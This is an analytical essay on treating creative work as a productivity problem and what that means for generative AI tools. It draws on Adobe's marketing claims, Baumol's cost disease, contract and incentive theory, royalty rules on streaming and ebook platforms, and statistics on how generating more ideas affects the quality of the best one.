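# The productivity framing of creative work and how it shapes AI tools

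## What does it mean to treat creative work as a productivity problem?

The productivity framing means judging creative work, and the tools for it, mainly by how much people finish per hour or per dollar. Companies that sell or adopt generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request) often describe its benefit this way: an advertising agency makes more banners in a day, a novelist completes more books in a year, and Netflix finishes visual effects sooner. Critics object that these measures leave out how good each work is, how long its maker had to think about it, and whether the maker got any better at the job. Economists in the 1960s were already asking what output per hour could mean for an orchestra, and their answer still helps distinguish creative work that benefits from speed from work that would suffer.

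### A supply chain for content

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, states the framing about as plainly as anyone. On March 18, 2025, Adobe (2025) announced new features for GenStudio, a suite of programs for marketing departments that it called an "end-to-end content supply chain solution". In manufacturing, a supply chain is the series of firms and steps that turns raw material into a delivered product. Here the product is "content", such as ads, emails, social media posts and pictures of merchandise. Adobe describes the problem as a shortage of content. Nearly two-thirds of the marketers in an Adobe survey expected demand for content to quintuple between 2024 and 2026, and Adobe said this put marketers and creative staff under "incredible pressure to deliver".

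GenStudio covers marketing work from planning to measuring results. At the planning stage, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) takes in requests for work, suggests which to do first and warns of risks to deadlines. A marketing team then uploads its plan to a second agent, which recommends visual styles and tactics for the campaign and generates the ads, emails and posts. Another tool, Firefly Creative Production, crops and adapts the files for each channel, since a large company may need thousands of variations a year. Designers and marketers comment on the work and approve it in linked review programs, and the ads go out through Google, Microsoft or LinkedIn. Adobe's analytics software then matches features of each picture, such as its colours and objects, with what customers did after seeing it, and the team uses the results to adjust the content.

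In a companion announcement from the same day, Adobe (2025) cited a study by the research firm Forrester, which found that companies using Adobe's Firefly image tools could scale up production of asset variants by 70% to 80% and cut the time they spend reviewing and fixing assets by up to 75% over three years. The agency Monks made 270 versions of one banner in a day. A client of the agency IPG Health got a new brand identity in weeks, a job that would once have taken months.

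All of these are counts of files or time. Adobe also applies two standards to the files themselves. One is whether an asset is "on-brand", meaning it follows the client's rules for how its material should look and sound. The other is conversion, the share of viewers who then buy something or sign up. A banner can meet both standards and still be dull, which may be fine for a banner.

The vocabulary has shifted somewhat since. In October Adobe (2025) wrote of an "insatiable demand for content", and the following April Adobe (2026) announced an agent that takes a campaign brief through to the delivery of final assets. The newest pitch, from November, is gentler and is aimed at professional designers, photographers and film editors. Adobe (2026) says that their own taste and judgment will shape the result, and promises them both greater "creative velocity" and "more time for their craft", although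 both depend on the same working hours.

### Hours, works and what a count leaves out

Economists define productivity as output divided by the hours of labour that went into it. This is easy to calculate when the units are alike. A workshop that used to make 100 identical chairs in 200 hours and now makes them in 100 has doubled its productivity. Creative work is harder to measure this way because each work is supposed to be different. In *The Arts in the "New Economy"* (2006), the economist William Baumol observed that the one fixed requirement for a new piece of music, dance or literature is that it cannot replicate an earlier one. The 270 banners can reasonably be added together because they are versions of a single design, but it is much less clear what a total of 270 songs would measure.

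The hours also fall into two kinds. Execution time is spent carrying out a work once it is clear what the work should be. Development time is spent finding, testing and revising the idea, and its first part, the search for ideas, is called ideation. In practice the two mix. For example, a painter who changes the composition halfway through is developing the idea while painting. Cropping, resizing and translating a finished ad are almost entirely execution.

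Suppose an illustrator works 40 hours a week and finishes two book covers, each taking eight hours of development and twelve of execution. A new tool halves the execution time, which frees twelve hours a week. The illustrator can spend those hours in at least four ways.

| Use of the freed hours | Hours worked | Covers finished | Development hours per cover | Covers per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
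| Before the tool | 40 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 |
| More covers | 40 | about 2.9 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Longer development | 40 | 2 | 14 | 0.05 |
| Study, such as life drawing | 40 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Rest | 28 | 2 | 8 | 0.07 |

If a tool saves an illustrator time, a count of finished covers shows a gain only if she uses that time to make more covers. Output per hour also reflects a shorter week, provided someone records the reduced hours. Neither measure shows a gain if she spends the time developing better ideas or learning to draw hands.

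Halving the execution time raised output by only 43% because each cover still needs eight hours of development. Even if execution took no time, the illustrator would spend every working hour on development and finish five covers a week, two and a half times as many as at the start. To finish more than that, the illustrator would have to spend less time thinking about each cover.

People also use "quality" to mean two different things. Artistic quality is how good a work is as a work of its kind, in the judgment of skilled practitioners, critics or attentive audiences. Market appeal is how much people buy, read, rate or click it. Economists often call market appeal "quality" because sales are recorded and artistic quality mostly isn't. The two can go together, as they do in the many good books that sell. But a marketer who learns from GenStudio's analytics that pictures with a beach in them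 attract more customers has learned something about market appeal. That is close to the whole point of an advertisement, which is meant to sell, but a tool that raises the appeal of poems may or may not be improving them.

### The string quartet

In the mid-1960s, Baumol and his Princeton colleague William Bowen set out to explain why theatres, orchestras, opera houses and dance companies were always short of money. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) attributed the shortage to technology rather than extravagance. Output per hour across the economy had grown by roughly 2% a year for half a century, but live performance left little room for labour-saving inventions, "since the end product is the labor of the performer". Their best-known example, which the composer Matthew Guerrieri quotes in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. It takes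 four players a total of three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to perform it with much less. If the players raced through it in half an hour, their output per hour would rise by half, but the audience would hear a different and probably worse performance.

The financial damage comes from rising wages. Musicians could in principle do other work, so their pay has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, or too few people will take up the profession. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, modelled this with an economy of two sectors. Output per hour is constant in one and grows at a steady rate r in the other. Labour is the only cost, and wages are equal in both sectors and also grow at r. In the growing sector, each unit takes fewer hours to produce, which offsets the higher wages and keeps the cost of a unit flat. In the other sector, the hours per unit don't fall,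 so the cost of a unit rises as fast as wages. The ratio of the rising cost to the flat one therefore grows in proportion to e^(rt), where t is the number of years. With r at 2%, the ratio doubles in about 35 years and quadruples in about 70.

If the hourly wage is $50, a quartet that takes three hours of labour costs $150, and so does a table that takes a carpenter three hours. Thirty-five years later, the wage is $100. Better machines have cut the time needed to make the table to an hour and a half, so it still costs $150. The quartet still takes three hours, so it now costs $300, even though the musicians work as hard as before and earn the same hourly wage as the carpenter. Economists call this the cost disease.

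Guerrieri goes through the usual replies. The theory allows for some live acts to make a great deal of money, but it requires their tickets to keep getting more expensive relative to other things, as tickets for the Rolling Stones have. If managers held down pay instead, skilled players would leave. In an interview some thirty years after the book, published in the Symphony Orchestra Institute's *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, Baumol said an orchestra could escape in the long run only by replacing professionals with amateurs or steadily cutting the number of musicians. Either would improve the orchestra's finances by changing the orchestra itself. In 1967 he had already warned of an "inherent threat to quality" as rising costs turned some activities into luxuries and left others to amateurs.

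Although the quartet's relative cost doubles in the example, a listener on the ordinary wage would have to work three hours to hire it in the first year and the same three hours 35 years later. Measured in hours of work, the price of the music stays the same while the price of the tables falls. Baumol himself came to stress this. A society whose productivity is rising almost everywhere can afford more of everything, including concerts, and he attributed the belief that it must cut back to "a sort of money illusion". The cost disease therefore explains why live art looks ever more expensive beside manufactured goods, but it gives no reason to think that anyone should perform it faster.

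How far the argument applies beyond live music depends on the part labour plays in the product. Baumol contrasted the musician with the maker of an air conditioner, whose customer "neither knows nor cares how much labor went into it", so a factory can use less labour without the buyer losing anything. He called the difference a matter of degree, and recordings show why. Three hours of playing can reach a million listeners, although recording does not reduce the 45 minutes the players need to perform the piece. Productivity is enormous if it is measured by audience size per hour of performance, as the economist Peter Albin measured it in his review of the 1966 book.

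People value a resized advertisement, like an air conditioner, for how well it works, not for how it was made. Nobody who sees a banner on a phone cares that a designer spent twenty minutes cropping it. If software can do the job just as well in a second, the only person who might lose out is the designer who used to charge for those twenty minutes.

Novels, illustrations, films and compositions fall somewhere between. A reader does not buy a novelist's hours in the way a concertgoer buys a violinist's, so the quartet example does not prove that AI cannot speed up writing. Guerrieri thinks composers may be partly immune to the cost disease, since new repertoire counts as a gain in productivity. But as with the quartet, some of the hours spent on a novel shape the product. Reducing the typing time gets the reader the same book sooner, while removing the months in which the author worked out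 that the second narrator had to go results in a different book.

Mixed work also tends to drift towards the quartet's end of the scale. Baumol noted in 2006 that film and television are not generally immune from cost disease, because handicraft comes to dominate their budgets as other costs shrink. New Music USA's *William G. Baumol and You* applies the idea to independent artists. Software keeps reducing the time they spend on marketing, finances and taxes, until nearly all the remaining cost is the art itself. The illustrator's development work likewise rose from 40% of the hours on each cover before the tool to 57% after it, so thinking now takes up most of the time that limits how many covers a publisher can get.

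### The case for speed

These objections do little to weaken the sellers' case for automating routine commercial work, where that case is strongest. Estée Lauder, which Adobe lists as a customer, has nearly 25 brands and sells in roughly 150 countries and territories. If one of those brands needed a single campaign picture in 20 languages, eight formats and three versions for different groups of customers, that would make 480 files. The idea is the same in all of them, but without automation somebody has to make each one by hand. It is hard to see what artistic value depends on a person doing the three-hundredth crop, and few people trained as designers to do that work.

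Adobe did not invent the pressure to produce more content. In its *Australian marketing teams brace for more than 5X growth in content demand* (2025), 61% of the marketers surveyed named personalised content as a driver of demand, 49% named customers who move between channels before buying, and 42% named the shift towards video and audio. Adobe's *2026 AI and Digital Trends in Content Creation and Management* adds a newer reason, that companies now have to market to AI agents as well as to people. A firm that ignores these changes while its competitors respond to them will probably lose sales.

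The cost disease can also support the sellers' case. Designers' pay has to keep pace with other people's, so if a poster takes as many hours to lay out as it did twenty years ago, posters get steadily more expensive compared with most other things a business buys. The first customers to give them up will be those with the least money, such as a corner shop or an amateur theatre. Faster execution makes posters affordable for them again. It may also help the art. Adobe says Estée Lauder's creative teams use the time they recover to work on new artistic concepts, and it quotes an executive at Comcast's Xfinity brand who expects staff to spend less time managing work and more on storytelling. If that happens, time once spent on execution will go to developing ideas, as a critic of the productivity framing would want.

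The demand figures deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they come from Adobe, which sells software for meeting that demand, and they record what marketers expect or remember rather than what anyone produced. Adobe's surveys have also repeated much the same forecast with later end dates. In *Demand for content shows no sign of slowing* (2023), about two-thirds of more than 2,600 respondents expected demand to grow between fivefold and twentyfold within two years. In the survey behind the GenStudio announcement, which Adobe ran among 2,841 marketers in early 2024, nearly the same share expected a fivefold rise by 2026. In a later Adobe survey of more than 1,600 marketers, 71% expected demand to grow at least fivefold by 2027. If demand rose fivefold from 2023 to 2025 and fivefold again by 2027, it would reach 25 times its 2023 level.

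In that later survey, 62% of the marketers said demand had grown at least fivefold over the previous two years, so their recollections roughly match the forecast. Demand has probably risen a lot, but the fivefold figure seems unreliable. "Demand" here means what companies ask of their marketing teams, so the survey doesn't show that anyone wanted to see five times as many ads.

If the figures are right, they cast doubt on the promise of free time. A team that must deliver five times as many assets with the same staff has to cut the hours per asset by 80% just to keep its total hours the same. If Forrester's upper figure means 1.8 times as many variants from the same hours, the team would need almost three times the hours it has now. Many managers are also hoping for more volume. Adobe's *2025 AI and Digital Trends* (2025) reports that 86% of senior executives expected generative AI to bring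 significant improvements in the speed and volume of content production that year. Teams gain time for craft only if the tools increase output by more than demand grows, or if someone with the authority to do so decides to leave part of the demand unmet.

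## Why is output counted when quality is also wanted?

A marketing director whose team delivers fewer files than requested has to explain the shortfall to whoever controls the budget. She can count the missing files, but she can't put a number on how much better the delivered ones are. Contracts for creative work have the same problem. An illustrator and a publisher may both know that a cover came out badly, but if they go to court over the fee, the number of covers and the delivery date are much easier to prove than the cover's quality.

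### What a contract can name

Economists call this sort of quality "observable but not verifiable" because both parties can see it but can't prove it to a judge. Richard Caves (2006) suggests in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries* that this may explain why film contracts specify the screenplay and key actors but not how good the film must be.

Caves traces the odd contracts of creative industries to a few basic properties. One, named after the Hollywood slogan "nobody knows anything", is that what buyers will pay for a new film or novel stays very uncertain until the makers have spent all the money and released the finished work. This uncertainty is about market appeal. An editor can be quite sure that a manuscript is good and still have no idea whether it will sell. A publisher who wants to pay for quality in advance can't prove artistic quality or predict market appeal,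 but anyone can check a word count.

Caves calls another property "art for art's sake". Artists enjoy artistic work enough to do it for less than they could earn elsewhere, and they care how they do it. Caves calls workers in the business without such tastes, such as accountants and printers, "humdrum". An artist's preferences about method are hard to write into a contract, and the creative urge often doesn't fit deadlines. *An Economic Theory of Avant-Garde and Popular Art* (Cowen and Tabarrok, 2000) describes artists as choosing between the money from selling to the market and the satisfaction of pleasing themselves. Pay therefore only partly determines how long an artist spends on a piece.

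Buyers have partial substitutes for measuring quality. People in the trade rank artists by talent, which Caves calls the A-list/B-list property, and a producer can name an A-list artist in a contract. This helps most when the work needs many contributors, because one bad performance can ruin an otherwise good film. It helps less when an illustrator is unknown, or when a good illustrator could produce either a careful cover or a quick one.

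### Artists who want more hours at work

The artists Caves describes accept low pay because they like their work. *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994), by the Australian economist David Throsby, had already modelled how such people divide their time. The usual theory of labour supply treats work as an unpleasant way to get income, so people trade it off against leisure. In Throsby's model, artists get satisfaction from both the hours they spend on art and the goods that money buys, and they take other jobs to pay the bills.

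In Throsby's model, an artist spends (T × w_n − c)/(w_n − w_a) hours a week on art, where T is the hours available, c is the weekly cost of living, and w_a and w_n are the hourly wages for art and the other job. Suppose a painter has 40 hours and needs $800. She earns $10 an hour painting and $30 an hour teaching software to office staff, so she spends 20 hours on each. If the teaching wage rises to $40, she teaches for about 13 hours and paints for nearly 27, still earning $800, whereas conventional reasoning might have her teach more. Raising the painting wage to $15 instead would have the same effect on her hours.

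*Living Art* (Rengers and Madden, 2000) tested these predictions on 1992–93 survey data from several hundred Australian artists. Among creative artists such as writers, painters and composers who also had other work, twice the outside wage was associated with 2.6 more hours a week on art and 9.4 fewer on the other job. Actors, dancers and musicians showed a similar pattern. But twice the wage from art was associated with about six fewer hours of art, the opposite of what the model predicts. Rengers and Madden think the sample mixed struggling artists with established ones who treat art as a regular job. The study compared different artists at one time, so it can't show what any of them would do after a raise.

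Money is still a constraint. In the same survey, creative artists' average wage from their main art, after professional costs, was minus $1.35 an hour. Three decades later, in 2021–22, Australian artists earned an average of 54,500 Australian dollars, only 23,200 of it from creative work, according to Nicholson's *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills* (2024). Throsby's *Preferred work patterns of creative artists* links greater financial security to a greater ability among artists to work the creative hours they want.

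Throsby's model offers some support to the sellers of AI. If a novelist writes product descriptions to pay the rent and a tool lets her finish them in half the time, her outside wage doubles for as long as clients keep paying the same price per description. She can then spend the saved hours on the novel. The model is less useful for deciding whether the tool should help write the novel, because it lumps all artistic hours together, and a writer may love working out a plot and hate proofreading, or enjoy both.

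### When one task is counted and another isn't

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains when it backfires for an employer to reward only the part of a job that can be counted. In its simplest case, a factory worker has to make many goods and make them well. The employer can count the goods but not judge their quality, so a piece rate, a fixed payment per item, may lead the worker to make more of them and take less care. The article also discusses some reformers' proposals to tie teachers' pay to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

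In the formal model, a worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. Effort has a personal cost, and the worker chooses how much to give to each task. Suppose the employer can measure one task exactly and can't measure the other at all. Write B₁ for what another hour of the counted task is worth to the employer, B₂ for the same on the uncounted task, and k for how much uncounted effort the worker drops for each extra hour of counted effort. Provided the worker still does some of both, the best rate is

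α = B₁ − kB₂.

Say an hour of finishing covers is worth $30 to a publisher and an hour of thinking about them is worth $60. If each extra hour of finishing takes a quarter of an hour away from thinking, the publisher should offer $15 per hour of finishing rather than $30. If it takes away half an hour, the best rate is zero. Measurement errors make the worker's pay depend partly on luck, which lowers the best rate further if she dislikes risk.

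The result depends on the two tasks competing. Sometimes doing one makes the other easier, as when a potter who has thrown a hundred bowls finds it easier to design the next one. Then k is negative, and the employer should pay a higher rate for output than it would otherwise. People who say that volume makes artists better are in effect claiming that k is negative, at least for some makers and some kinds of practice.

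Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which the whole job is worthless without the uncounted task, and an hour on either task is equally burdensome to the worker. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no piece rate, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. People will do some work without extra pay because they don't find all of it unpleasant, and they are willing to divide that work between the tasks as the employer asks. But even a small piece rate makes the counted task the only one that earns more, so workers put all their effort into it.

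Artists fit the assumption about willing work unusually well, given what Caves and Throsby describe, but fit the assumption of indifference between tasks rather badly. An illustrator who cares about the drawing will resist the incentive of a small piece rate for longer than the model's worker would, and on a fixed wage she may spend more time on the drawing than the publisher wants. Record companies worry about this. Caves notes that the advance they pay a musician usually also has to cover recording costs, which gives a perfectionist a reason to finish recording.

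Fixed pay is only one remedy. An employer can also check quality directly, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often check it carefully. Another option is to split the job, giving the easily counted tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. A design studio might pay per file for resizing and keep its art director on a salary. Software that does the resizing divides the work in a similar way. It leaves people mostly with work that is hard to count, so paying them per file makes even less sense.

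The remaining remedy is to let workers own what their uncounted effort builds up, such as a brand or a loyal clientele. Owners lose by neglecting these assets, so tying their pay closely to current output does less damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They also think the theory may explain why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. That seems plausible for a freelancer with a byline, since bad articles damage her reputation, but a freelancer who makes unsigned banners has much less reputation to protect.

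### The same tool in a 40-hour week

A small calculation shows how much the choice of reward can matter once AI speeds up execution. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Each piece takes e hours of execution and d hours of development, and its artistic quality is the square root of d. Quality thus keeps rising with thought, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. In a 40-hour week the artist makes 40/(e + d) pieces, with a total quality of

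40√d/(e + d).

The total is greatest when its derivative with respect to d is zero, which gives e + d = 2d, or d = e. If execution takes eight hours per piece, the artist should spend another eight on development. Now AI cuts execution to two hours.

| Plan | Development hours per piece | Pieces a week | Quality of each | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, highest total | 8 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
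| With AI, highest total | 2 | 10 | 1.41 | 14.14 |
| With AI, same development | 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 11.31 |
| With AI, same number of pieces | 14 | 2.5 | 3.74 | 9.35 |
| With AI, one piece | 38 | 1 | 6.16 | 6.16 |

Someone who wants the highest total quality will use the tool to make four times as many pieces, each half as good. Someone who still needs two and a half pieces a week can use the same tool to make each one about a third better. The tool helps the first person more, doubling their total quality. An artist who makes one piece a week sees its quality rise only from 5.66 to 6.16, because she was already spending 32 hours on development and the six extra hours add little.

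An artist who cares about quality would still spend less time thinking about each piece once a machine has made the drawing faster, because she could use that time to start other pieces. When a new piece took at least eight hours to execute, it was worth making the most of each one. Now that execution takes two hours, starting another piece takes much less work. Her week still contains 20 hours of development, but they are spread over ten pieces.

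How far this holds depends on how quickly quality rises with development time. If quality is d to the power a instead of the square root of d, the best development time is ae/(1 − a) for any a below 1, as long as at least one piece fits into the week. Development then takes up a fraction a of the artist's time whatever e is, so the tool adds no development hours to the week. If a is 1 or more, the artist does best to spend the whole week on one piece.

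| Value of a | Before AI | With AI | Change in quality per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 pieces, 2.7 development hours each | 15 pieces, 0.7 hours each | −29% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 pieces, 8 hours each | 10 pieces, 2 hours each | −50% |
| 0.8 | 1 piece, 32 hours | 4 pieces, 8 hours each | −67% |
| 1 | 1 piece, 32 hours | 1 piece, 38 hours | +19% |

Resized ads, simple stock pictures and background music for shops probably belong near the top of the table, because a little thought gives them most of their value and buyers want a lot of them. Magazine illustrations and genre novels in a long series seem closer to the middle. A literary novel, a feature film script or a design for a concert hall may be nearer to the last row, since a half-developed one can be nearly useless. Caves's O-ring property suggests a similar placement for work with many contributors, because the whole project loses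 its value if any part falls below a minimum standard. These placements are rough, and a single writer's books can fall in different rows.

Adding up quality is also open to question. Ten pictures of quality 1.41 are better than two and a half of quality 2.83 only if someone has a use for ten. Caves describes creative goods as endlessly varied but often close substitutes. A reader with time for one novel this month will choose the best available and gain nothing from nine weaker ones, although ten readers with different tastes might each find something to like. The sum therefore makes more sense for a picture library, which serves many people, than for one person's bookshelf.

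### How artists actually get paid

A client who pays a flat fee per asset rewards the number of pieces, not their total quality or the quality of each one. The illustrator earns most by doing only as much development as the client will accept. If that is one hour per piece, she can make 4.4 pieces a week before AI and 13.3 with it, all of quality 1. Quality then depends mainly on the client's willingness to send work back. If the client insists on four hours of development per piece, she can still make 6.7 pieces a week with the tool, each at twice the quality.

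Larger commissions, for a single portrait or a brand identity, often carry a flat fee too. Once the client has signed, an extra day of development brings the artist no more money, so the incentive to do it comes from pride or the hope of another commission. Screenwriters' option contracts handle this better. Caves describes how a producer pays a writer for the right to buy a finished script at an agreed price within a period such as six months. The producer can read the script and decline to buy it without proving that it is bad, which gives the writer a reason to make it good even though no contract defines what good means.

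Galleries and publishers tie pay to sales. A gallery and a painter typically divide the revenue, so each has less reason to put in effort than a sole owner would. If the painter keeps half, an extra $100 worth of work pays for itself only when it adds $200 to sales. Caves (2003), in *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, finds such revenue sharing common across the arts. Royalties work similarly for authors. Amazon's self-publishing service pays 70% of an ebook's list price, less delivery costs, in some territories and 35% otherwise (Amazon, *Earn more with us*). If price and sales are equal, a writer earns the same from a book that took ten years as from one that took ten days. She keeps earning as long as the book sells, so a royalty gives her some of the ownership that Holmström and Milgrom's theory recommends, but it rewards market appeal.

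Amazon's subscription service, Kindle+, pays authors by pages read rather than by sales. It was called Kindle Unlimited until October 2026, when Amazon changed the name but kept the rules and the monthly price of $11.99 (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*). According to *Royalties in Kindle+*, Amazon sets the size of a fund each month and divides it among authors according to their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listen to. A page counts only the first time a given subscriber gets to it. Unread pages earn nothing, so padding a dull book won't help much. But a page that a reader goes back to ten times earns the same as one she skims and forgets.

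Suppose an author can spend six months writing either one 300-page novel that 2,000 subscribers finish or three weaker novels of the same length, each finished by 1,000. The better novel earns a share for 600,000 pages, and the three weaker ones earn a share for 900,000. The better novel would need 3,000 readers to earn as much. If every author chooses to write three weaker novels and subscribers don't read more than before, the same reading is divided among more books, and the average book earns less. Amazon's *Paperback Submission Guidelines* limit how many titles one person can create, which restrains volume without requiring Amazon to judge whether the books are good.

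Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue as royalties. It divides the recording portion by each recording's share of streams, with no fixed rate per stream. An hour of two-minute songs produces 30 streams and an hour of six-minute songs produces 10, so longer songs earn less for the same listening time. In 2024, a musician whose latest release had several six-minute tracks told ABC News (*You use Spotify to listen to music*) that the demand for churning out short songs was "antithetical to creative people".

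Spotify has also made it less profitable to upload large numbers of tracks that few people play. Since April 2024, under its *Track monetization eligibility* rules, a track has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months and a minimum number of separate listeners, which Spotify keeps secret. Someone who uploads 90 tracks that each get 900 plays a year will earn no recording royalties from those 81,000 plays, though a single track with the same total would qualify. TuneCore, which distributes music to streaming services, lists a further rule that recordings of white noise and similar sounds must last at least two minutes. But among tracks that meet these thresholds, a stream of a great song counts the same as a stream of a forgettable one.

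Many designers and film editors work for a salary. Under the multitask model, fixed pay works best when the uncounted part of the job matters most. But a salary protects development time only if the employer doesn't judge or reward people by how much they produce. A salaried designer whose manager reviews her by the number of assets she delivered, or promotes the colleague who delivered more, has much the same reason to hurry as a freelancer paid per file.

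## Do more ideas produce a better best idea?

A designer who makes more than she needs can deliver only the best of it, so making more may improve quality instead of competing with it. This is probably the strongest argument for volume in creative work, and it is much older than AI. Alex Osborn, a partner in an advertising company, began experimenting with group idea sessions in 1939 because his employees' ideas disappointed him. The method became brainstorming. *Not Quite Equal Odds* (Friis-Olivarius and Christensen, 2019) quotes his claim that it is "almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation". He wanted people to welcome wild ideas and judge them later.

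### Hits and attempts

The psychologist Dean Simonton spent two decades comparing how much eminent people produced with how often they succeeded. He concluded that successes rise in proportion to attempts, which he called the equal-odds rule. In the wording that appears in *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, the relationship between hits and total works is "positive, linear, stochastic, and stable". Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as an equation, which in slightly different letters is

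H = hT + u.

T is the number of works a person produces, H is the number of hits, h is the average hit rate, and u covers whatever makes that person do better or worse than average. A composer who writes twice as many pieces can expect twice as many good ones, but the average quality of the pieces stays the same.

Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon had written correlated at about 0.61 with the number of citations they received (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none), and the rule fitted the data well. But individual surgeons deviated widely from it. An earlier ranking had placed a surgeon named Elsberg among the ten most creative of the 50, but he fell near the bottom once Forthmann and Dumas adjusted for how much he had published.

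*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence for the arts, with data on millions of films, songs and books. Any work in a career was as likely as any other to be its biggest hit. The paper splits each work's success into a part that stays with the maker and a part that varies from work to work, which it calls luck. For book authors, luck accounted for about 55% of the variation in success, measured on a logarithmic scale. A novelist who can't tell which of her books will succeed has a reason to write several.

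"Success" here means audience size, such as the number of people who rated a book on Goodreads, so these findings are about market appeal. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, scores 4.8 for the part of success that stays with the maker from one work to the next, while Christopher Nolan scores 1,719. Janosov and colleagues wrote in September 2019 that average ratings give much the same results as audience size. But Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, cites correlations from their article of only 0.022 between popularity and quality ratings for books and 0.15 for films.

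The equal-odds rule also describes people working at a pace they mostly chose themselves. A novelist whose publisher makes her write twice as fast may not have twice as many successes, because each book would get less of her time. Friis-Olivarius and Christensen gave 154 students in Copenhagen three minutes per object to list unusual uses for things like a brick or a shoe. Students who listed more ideas also had somewhat better ones on average, with a correlation of 0.32, so higher volume was associated with even better results than the rule implies. The link was strong among students who scored high on the personality trait of openness to experience and absent among those who scored low. Perhaps the same ability gives some people both more ideas and better ones, in which case telling everyone else to list more would not help them much.

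### What can be gained by choosing

Even if volume and skill are unrelated, a larger set of ideas should contain a better best idea. *And, not or*, a study of scientific publishing, demonstrates this with more than 1,000 papers by one American scientist. The larger a random sample of those papers, the more citations its most cited paper tended to have, even though every sample came from the same collection.

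The size of the gain is easy to work out if quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let μ be the average quality of an idea and σ the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ideas differ. If someone has n independent ideas and can tell which is best, its expected quality is

μ + σm(n),

where m(n) is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. An idea 1.54 standard deviations above average beats about 94% of ideas, and one at 3.24 beats about 99.94%. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and the next 900 ideas add only another 0.73.

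If the value of ideas is more lopsided than a bell curve, producing more of them improves the best one by more than this. *Scientific Creativity* presents Simonton's argument that an idea has to meet several criteria at once, so failing any one of them ruins it. Most ideas would then be worth nothing, and a few would be worth a great deal. If, for example, an idea's value is e^z, where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 1,000 ideas is typically worth over five times as much as the best of 10.

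But the formula requires the ideas to be independent, and ideas from one source often aren't. A hundred advertisements built on the same slogan will mostly succeed or fail with the slogan. Write the quality of each idea, in standard deviations from the average, as

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where Z is common to the whole set, ε belongs to the single idea and ρ is the correlation in quality between any two ideas. Choosing among them can only exploit the differences in ε, so the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.64, the factor is 0.6, and the best of 100 ideas is about 1.50 standard deviations above average. That is slightly worse than the best of 10 independent ideas.

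Someone also has to recognise the best idea. If a judge's ratings correlate with true quality at r, the gain from picking the top-rated idea is r times what a perfect judge would get. With r at 0.5, the pick from 100 independent ideas is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than a perfect judge would get from 10.

| Number of ideas | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Similar ideas (ρ = 0.64), perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge with r = 0.5 | Similar ideas, judge with r = 0.5 |
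|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

The values in the last column are lower than multiplying the two reductions would suggest, because when ideas are nearly equal in quality, the judge's errors are more likely to outweigh the differences between them. A perfect judge gets 0.56 from two independent ideas, which is more than this judge gets from 100 similar ones.

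### GPT-4 against a design class

A language model mainly changes the number of ideas. In *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (2023), Girotra, Meincke and colleagues compared ideas from students with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. They randomly selected 200 student ideas from a 2021 product design class at an elite university, which had asked students to invent a physical product for college students that would sell for less than about $50. One student proposed a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away for walking. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from essentially the same instructions, and 100 more after the researchers showed it some highly rated student ideas.

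College-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 people rating each idea. On a scale where 0% means everyone definitely would not buy the product and 100% means everyone definitely would, the students' ideas averaged 40.4%, GPT-4's averaged 46.8%, and those it produced when given good examples averaged 49.3%.

Girotra and colleagues found a much larger gap in speed. They estimated that a person working with GPT-4 could produce 800 ideas an hour, compared with 20 for a person alone, which cut the cost of an idea from about $25 to $0.63. They argued that a model's erratic output is an advantage in generating ideas. An airline wants a pilot who lands safely every time, but when it is looking for a new business, it would rather have one brilliant idea and nine useless ones than ten decent ones.

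By the selection formula, the best of 20 independent ideas is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above average, and the best of 800 about 3.18. Generating 40 times as many ideas therefore increases that margin by about 70%. If the 800 ideas were correlated at 0.64 and the 20 were independent, the best of the 800 would be expected to be only 1.91 standard deviations above average, barely better than the best of the 20.

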